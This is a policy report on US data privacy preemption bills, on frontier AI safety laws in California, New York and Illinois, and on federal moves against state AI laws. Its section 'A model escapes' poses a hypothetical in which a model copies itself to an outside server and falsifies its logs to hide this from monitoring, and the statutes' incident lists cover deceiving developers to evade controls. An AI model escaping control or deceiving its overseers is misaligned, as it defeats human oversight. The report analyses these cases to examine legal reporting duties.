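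Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, calls preemption and private lawsuits "endgame issues". Legislators have plenty of existing text to copy on both, but they settle these issues last because they are so contested. In 2020 he and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, proposed a "grand bargain" in which Congress would preempt many state privacy laws in return for strong federal protections, including some right to redress for serious injuries.

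### The bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act followed that approach. Its sponsors were Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the committee's senior Republican. The bill would have displaced state laws "covered by the provisions" of the act but preserved 16 categories, including breach notification laws and general consumer protection laws. It would also have preserved Illinois's biometric and genetic privacy laws and Californians' right to sue over data breaches. Individuals could have sued under the federal act starting two years after it became law, but only after notifying officials.

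The committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. As Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, controlled which bills reached a vote. According to Kerry, she kept this one off the floor because California's leaders objected to it preempting their state's laws. He had spoken to influential California representatives who were willing to vote for it anyway, so it would probably have passed the House. The Senate was a harder obstacle. Cantwell, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill there, said it had "major enforcement holes".

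In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, released a joint draft called the American Privacy Rights Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), it used the same phrase, "covered by the provisions", and again had a long list of exceptions, including general consumer protection laws and state laws on employee and health privacy. Individuals could sue without the two-year wait. The draft no longer exempted Illinois's biometric law itself, but in some cases people suing under the federal act could claim the remedies that Illinois or California law provided.

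A subcommittee approved the new bill in May. Some Republicans objected to a provision against discrimination in the use of personal data, so McMorris Rodgers dropped it, and many Democrats and advocacy groups then withdrew their support. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed private lawsuits. House Republican leaders reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to take the bill to the full committee, which cancelled its session on 27 June.

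The bargain behind the 2022 and 2024 bills gave each party something it wanted but also a reason to refuse. The Speaker who blocked the 2022 bill objected to preemption, and a leading Republican critic of the 2024 bill objected to private lawsuits.

### The SECURE Data Act

Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025, and those on the House committee stopped seeking a joint bill with Democrats and set up their own working group in February. Its leader, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, introduced the SECURE Data Act on 22 April 2026. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee released a matching bill for banks at the same time, so the rivalry between committees that had held up breach legislation in 2006 was less of a problem.

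The bill before the U.S. Congress would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", and it lists no exceptions. The table compares it with the two earlier bills.

| Term | 2022 bill | 2024 draft | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law displaced | Laws "covered by the provisions" of the act | Same phrase | Any law that "relates to" the act's provisions |
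| State law spared | 16 categories, plus named Illinois and California laws | Many categories, including health and employee privacy | None listed |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, after two years | Yes | No |
| Limit on collection | What a requested product needs, or one of 17 permitted purposes | What a requested product needs, or one of 15 permitted purposes | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
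| Right to cure | Before suits against smaller businesses or for court orders | Before some suits for court orders | Before any enforcement action, 45 days |
| Furthest stage | Approved by full committee | Approved by subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing |

The change of wording matters because courts have read "relates to" broadly in other statutes. At the June hearing, Pallone said the bill would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls and breach notification as well as privacy, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill* describes a narrower effect, in which the bill would probably displace state consumer privacy laws and data broker registries, and possibly some industry-specific laws. Judges would have to decide which state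 laws survive, because the bill does not specify them.

The bill's limits on data collection are close to those in Virginia's law. Under the bill, the torch app in the previous section could probably sell a Marylander's location if it disclosed the purpose and got consent, although Maryland now forbids such a sale.

Supporters of the federal bill defend its omission of private lawsuits by pointing to the states. In the ITIF article *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work*, Johnson (2026) notes that the vast majority of state privacy laws leave enforcement to attorneys general. That is true, but when one state passes a weak law, other states can pass stronger ones and its own legislature can strengthen it the following year, and the federal bill would prevent both.

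Some Republicans had doubts too. Kat Cammack of Florida told the hearing that companies should need people's consent before sharing their data. The bill requires consent only for sensitive data. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP called the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing before the end of the year "vanishingly small" and said no bipartisan bill had any real momentum (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

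### Why California opposed a federal ceiling

California's privacy agency wrote to Congress opposing the SECURE Data Act five days after Joyce introduced it. The agency argued that the bill would take protections away from more than 100 million Americans, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). Californians could lose the state's data broker deletion website and its rules on browser opt-out signals. The bill would require only a federal study of such signals, due within three years. The bill is stricter than California's act in requiring companies to get consent to use sensitive data, but the agency says it covers fewer kinds of it.

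California also had a political reason to resist. Its legislature cannot weaken the privacy act that voters approved in 2020, but Congress could give companies weaker rules by passing a law that overrides the act.

It is less clear that the 2022 bill would have left Californians worse off. It allowed lawsuits over many more violations than California's act does, and it would have let the state's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. California's attorney general and nine others still objected, partly because states would no longer be able to "legislate responsively" as technology changed. Even a strong federal ceiling would take away states' power to amend the rules in this way.

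States without a privacy law can have the same objection. Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, so the SECURE Data Act would give its residents new rights. The state's consumer protection office still opposed the bill because it would prevent the legislature from passing a stronger law, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

### What would one national law save?

Supporters of preemption often cite cost. In 2022 ITIF estimated that if every state passed its own privacy law and Congress did not act, those laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years.

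A total calculated this way depends heavily on how much of the work done to comply with one law also satisfies the next. Suppose a retailer spends $1 million to comply with the first state's law. If each of the other 49 laws costs another $1 million, the total is $50 million, and a single national law that cost $1 million to comply with would save $49 million. If each adds only $40,000, because the company mainly checks for differences and updates its notices, the total is just under $3 million and the saving is less than $2 million.

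The laws passed so far look more like the second case, since most states copied the same template and ITIF's own survey found them broadly similar. In Tech Brew's *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?*, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says companies are generally safe if they follow the strongest law. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, replies in the same article that this is getting harder as the laws diverge, and that applying every strict rule nationwide could drive users away by making apps more awkward to use. Losing those users could cost a company far more than the legal work.

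The $1 trillion estimate therefore probably far overstates what companies would save from uniformity alone. Some of the savings businesses hope for would come from weaker rules. ITIF recommends that Congress leave universal opt-outs, private lawsuits and limits on data collection out of a national law, and guarantee companies a chance to fix violations. A national law as strict as Maryland's would also end the patchwork, but it would save companies less.

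Small businesses have a stronger complaint because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the legal work. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that small businesses were struggling with the differences between states, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The SECURE Data Act would exempt many of them. It would cover companies with data on more than 200,000 consumers and at least $25 million in revenue, or with data on 100,000 consumers if at least a quarter of revenue comes from selling that data. A shop with 60,000 customers in Maryland must now follow that state's law. If the act passed and courts read its preemption clause broadly, the shop would have to follow neither law, and its customers would lose their rights under Maryland's law without gaining federal ones.

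### How delay changed the politics

Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee voted in July 2022, and 23 had them by November 2026. Kerry argues that this growth makes preemption harder, because more legislators and state officials would have to accept weaker protection for the people they represent. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, was willing to support preemption if the federal law was at least as strong as his state's.

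Resistance to a federal law is probably weaker than the number of state laws suggests, though. A legislator from a state with a basic Virginia-style law gives up little under a federal bill that copies that law, except the state's power to change it later. New opponents are more likely to come from states with stricter laws, and several states have been tightening theirs. Quinlan lists recent amendments in Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware. Under a bill based on the basic Virginia-style law, even Virginia would now probably lose its ban on selling precise location data.

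Companies are divided in a similar way. Each new state law gives them another reason to want a single rule, and business groups at the June hearing cited the 22 laws then in place. But, as with breach notification, a company that has already adapted to the state laws has less to gain from replacing them, and would have to rebuild parts of its system if the federal terms differed. A federal law modelled on the existing state laws would require less rebuilding, which makes the common template attractive to business.

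Industry increasingly wants one rule, but its allies in Congress have not offered more in return. The 2022 bill combined preemption with private lawsuits and new protection against discrimination, while the 2026 bill has broader preemption and neither concession. Republicans no longer needed Democratic votes in committee, and the weaker state laws, many of which industry had helped to write, gave them a precedent for leaving out private lawsuits. Kerry calls the draft an opening position, so Republicans may yet concede more, but he thinks the gap between the parties is much wider than it was in 2020.

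State privacy laws have also taken effect one at a time, without a deadline like the one that pushed Congress to compromise in 2003.

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and Pallone is in line to chair the House committee again, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). He could revive the approach of his 2022 bill. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and President Donald Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, so a new privacy law would still need Republican support.

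## 2024 to 2026: California, New York and Illinois enact matching frontier AI laws

A second state enacted a comprehensive privacy law almost three years after California passed its privacy act, and it used a different template. Frontier AI laws spread faster. California enacted the first in September 2025, and by July 2026 New York and Illinois had laws with nearly the same definitions and duties. California's governor had vetoed a much stricter earlier bill.

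### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. The bill covered AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models.

The bill, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That meant harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed such a risk. Before training began, they would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Companies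 that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules on audits and on which models the law covered.

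Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company used a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress".

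### The expert report

Newsom asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish how they manage risk, and whistleblowers, outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents would help the public and officials check what the companies published. One of the report's historical examples was tobacco, where the suppression of independent research limited consumers' choices and undermined stronger state policies.

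They also described evidence that had emerged since the veto. In May 2025 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. There was also evidence that models could often distinguish tests from real use, so tests might understate the danger. These findings partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

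Bommasani and colleagues advised states to reduce the burden on developers by aligning their standards with one another, and to leave room for federal action that gave people comparable protection. The laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted did both.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's second bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety protocol, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the board and the checks on computing customers. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had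 been careful enough, whereas SB 53 mainly concerns whether the developer disclosed its plans and followed them.

Some of the cuts came in the last weeks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), amendments made by 5 September had removed several provisions, including independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

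SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's first objection. It still covers only models above a computing threshold, and its added revenue threshold makes it focus on large companies even more than SB 1047 did. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out, quoting the expert report's warning that a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so its lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the choice of threshold.

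### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model, so a company cannot stay under it by splitting training into stages. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

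Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
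- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice to individual users and a model that repeats dangerous information already available from other sources. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

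SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The law sets no safety standard of its own, but a developer can be fined for not following its own framework. A cautious company that commits to more in its framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

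Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the model card or system card that many already publish with a new model.

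Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and some risks arise at that stage. Large frontier developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

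- Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

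If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal officials or certain colleagues about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

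Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to start-ups of that size. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so most large developers would probably worry more about bad publicity or a wider investigation.

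The public will learn much less from SB 53's incident reports than it has from breach notices. Breach notification laws let outsiders count breaches and identify the companies responsible. SB 53's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. Outsiders will have the companies' own frameworks and transparency reports, but not the incident reports that could show whether those documents are accurate.

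### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. It originally covered models that required more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

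The amending bill passed the Senate on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It repealed and replaced the text of the original act. The definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. So do the ten topics of the framework, though New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Some of the legislature's findings are also the same.

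New York kept a few provisions of its own. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a deadline also found in SB 1047. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will run the programme, and large frontier developers will pay for it. In California taxpayers cover the cost, which legislative staff thought might be a few million dollars a year for the Office of Emergency Services. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement with the office naming its main owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

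The new office can also write rules, and may consider making developers report or publish more than the act requires. California gave no official a similar power, and its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Developers' duties in New York could therefore diverge from those in California without another legislative vote.

The final act dropped the audit requirement and whistleblower section that were in earlier drafts, MultiState notes. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. MultiState suggests that this limit may help the act survive legal challenges. It resembles Proposition 12's limit to pork sold in California, which the Supreme Court stressed when it upheld that law.

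### Illinois adds an annual audit

Illinois legislators replaced the entire text of an older bill, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), with their version. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026 and the legislature gave it final approval on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

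The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines parts of both earlier laws. It has California's whistleblower rules, including the anonymous channel, but not its provisions on legal fees and burden of proof. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the higher penalties for repeat violations and the ownership statement from New York. Its main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no equivalent in the other two states.

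From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Its report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

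The audit requirement addresses a weakness in California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that without audits, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. But the auditor checks only whether a company has met its duties under one section of the act, chiefly whether it wrote an adequate framework and followed it. A company with a weak framework could pass. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

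The Illinois audit provisions closely resemble those of SB 1047. Both require a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including how it has empowered the senior staff responsible, and the lead auditor's signature. The audit was one of the main duties in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and California dropped it again from SB 53. Illinois has now made it law, and it will apply to companies based in California.

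### The three laws compared

The table is based on the text of the three statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the anonymous whistleblower channel as an Illinois addition, but California's SB 53 already required one.

| Term | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
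| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
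| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; anonymous channel at large frontier developers | No provisions | No retaliation; anonymous channel at large frontier developers |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
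| Duties that a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal standard also requires audits |

In all three states, the attorney general sues for civil penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action. California employees can sue over retaliation. People harmed by a model cannot sue under any of the three acts, though they keep any rights they have under other laws.

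### When a federal standard can replace state duties

Each law has a federal equivalence clause. Many breach notification laws have one too, but those accept federal rules that already existed for banks and hospitals. The AI clauses are for a federal standard that Congress has yet to create, and a state agency must approve that standard before any company can rely on it.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow to meet the state's rules for reporting critical safety incidents. The document's reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The reports can go to a federal agency instead of the state. A developer must declare to the office that it will use the federal standard, and if it then breaks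 the federal rules, it also violates California's law.

A federal guidance document is normally voluntary, but once California has designated such a document and a developer has opted in, the state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large frontier developer that does not follow it. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state's own rules. If the federal standard weakens and no longer meets the conditions, the office must cancel the designation.

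New York's clause works the same way, except that developers must also send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. In both states the clause covers only incident reporting, so even a federal standard that fully met the clause's terms would leave the framework and transparency report requirements, and California's whistleblower rules, in force.

The Illinois clause lets a federal standard replace much more of the state law, but it is harder to satisfy. A developer that follows a designated federal standard complies with the entire act to the extent that it meets that standard. The standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois. Those audits must cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit section does not expressly include.

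If Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, but did not require audits or preempt state law, California and New York could designate that law. A developer would then file one federal report and send New York a copy. Illinois could not designate the law, so the developer would still have to report to two Illinois offices and hire an auditor. If Congress allowed 15 days instead, California could accept the federal rule, but New York and Illinois probably could not, because 15 days is five times their own limit.

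These clauses give developers a reason to support a strong federal standard, since only a strong one would relieve them of state duties. But the clauses don't bind Congress, which can preempt the state laws on any terms, and preemption would relieve developers of those duties even if the federal standard were weak.

### A model escapes

From 1 January 2027, developers must report incidents in all three states. The Illinois framework and audit duties start a year later, but the law sets no later date for incident reporting.

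Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large frontier developer finds that a model it was using internally has copied itself to a rented server outside the company and is running there. Engineers shut it down within an hour, and nobody is hurt. The model used an access setting that someone had left open by mistake, and it did not hide what it was doing.

The developer does not have to report this to any state. Losing control of a model or copying its weights without permission is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. No catastrophic risk has materialised, and the model deceived nobody. The developer may have to mention the escape in its next summary of internal-use risk if the escape forms part of an assessment, but that summary could be weeks away. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the escape of a model's weights within 72 hours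 if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

Suppose the engineers also find that the model falsified its activity logs to hide the copying from the company's monitoring. This did not happen in a test, and the engineers conclude that a model that would do this poses a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception makes the event a critical safety incident, and the deadlines run from Monday morning.

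| Finding | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape without injury or deception | No report | No report | No report |
| Escape with deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, by 16 March | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on 4 March | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority, by 9 a.m. on 2 March | Same | Same |

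In the third case, a careful developer would also file the ordinary reports. It could send every office the same document by Thursday morning, because the states ask for much the same information: the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. As with breach notices, meeting the shortest deadline satisfies all three laws.

The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If the escaped model had deceived nobody but was interfering with a hospital's computers when the engineers found it, these acts would not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient was hurt, unless the situation met one of the other definitions. Most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

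The developer also decides whether the deception shows a "materially increased" risk, much as many breach laws let a company that loses data decide whether the risk of harm is high enough to notify people. California and Illinois legally protect an employee who disagrees and goes to the attorney general, but the New York act does not. None of the three acts requires the developer to tell the public or the owner of the rented server.

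### Why the laws converged so quickly

Within three months of Newsom signing California's AI law, Hochul had agreed to adopt most of its text, and Illinois followed about six months later. Other states did not copy California's breach notification law for two and a half years, until the ChoicePoint scandal prompted them to. New York and Illinois acted on AI without a comparable disaster to prompt them.

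The states moved less quickly than it appears, because legislators in all three were working on the subject before SB 53 passed. In the first half of 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted bills in New York and Illinois that would require published safety protocols and annual audits. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly opened with findings taken almost verbatim from SB 1047, changing "Californians" to "Illinoisans" and leaving out wildfire forecasting. The three states took 29 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to arrive at a common text.

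New York and Illinois quickly chose California's version over the others. By late 2025 it had already been through a veto, an expert review and a round of industry amendments, so another governor could adopt it with little risk. It also imposed few new costs on developers. The California and New York legislatures both found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and a company that had complied with SB 53 could use the same framework in New York. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

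State leaders also wanted a common text because they hoped it would become a national one. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. A shared template makes it harder to argue that Congress must step in to end a patchwork of state laws, and by then federal officials were already trying to stop states from regulating AI.

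But three states are a small sample, and Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all of them, so it is not yet clear whether SB 53's template can also win Republican support. Breach notification laws passed under Republican, Democratic and divided governments, and the Virginia privacy template also appealed to both parties.

Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts also introduced frontier AI bills in 2025, before SB 53 became law. Michigan's would have required annual audits. Neither state had enacted a bill by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed only California, New York and Illinois as having such laws. Both legislatures end their two-year terms around the turn of the year, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

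## 2025 to 2026: attempts to stop states from regulating AI

Four months before California enacted SB 53, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision, and a second attempt failed in the autumn. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that had them. A year later, his order had helped delay one major law, in Colorado, but had not stopped any of the three frontier AI laws.

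### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee amended that year's budget bill to add a moratorium, a bar on enforcing state law for a set period. It covered state and local laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with an exception for general laws that treated AI like other technology. It set no federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

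The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the bill has to stick to spending and taxes. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test.

Ted Cruz, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. After the Senate's parliamentarian asked for changes, his version applied the condition to $500 million in new money. Critics said the wording still put older grants at risk. If they were wrong, the condition was weak, because an equal split among the 50 states would have given each $10 million, which California could easily have turned down.

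Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on child safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to cut the period to five years and exempt such laws, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) treats this vote as the reason Trump turned to an executive order.

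The 99 votes for deletion overstate the opposition to overriding state AI laws, because one of them came from Cruz himself, once he had lost. But Republicans could lose only three of their own votes and still pass the budget bill, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly supported the idea. Weaver and Cease's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity by the Numbers* reports that a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. The defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans disliked the plan too, so the leaders left it out in early December. The White House already had an alternative,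 a draft executive order that had leaked on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025).

### The executive order of December 2025

An executive order cannot invalidate a state statute, as Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* points out. It can direct how federal officials use their existing powers, but it does not override state law as a federal statute can. An agency can override state law only if Congress gave it that power. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore depended on judges agreeing with the Justice Department and on agencies having enough authority.

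The table lists the order's main instructions, from the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and their results by early December 2026.

| Section | Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; the Justice Department has since opposed laws in Colorado and Minnesota |
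| 4 | Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still late in June; no sign of it since |
| 5 | Commerce to deny states on the list their remaining broadband money; other agencies to consider conditions on grants | 11 March 2026 for the broadband notice | No sign that any state has lost money over an AI law |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a reporting standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list in June |
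| 7 | FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that change AI models' "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; no sign of a final version |
| 8 | White House advisers to recommend a law preempting conflicting state laws | None | Policy framework sent to Congress in March |

Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the date of the task force. The June position comes from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually sides with business.

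Sections 4 and 6 matter most to frontier developers. The Commerce list had to include laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. A federal reporting standard could have overlapped with much of SB 53. Neither the list nor the standard had progressed by the summer.

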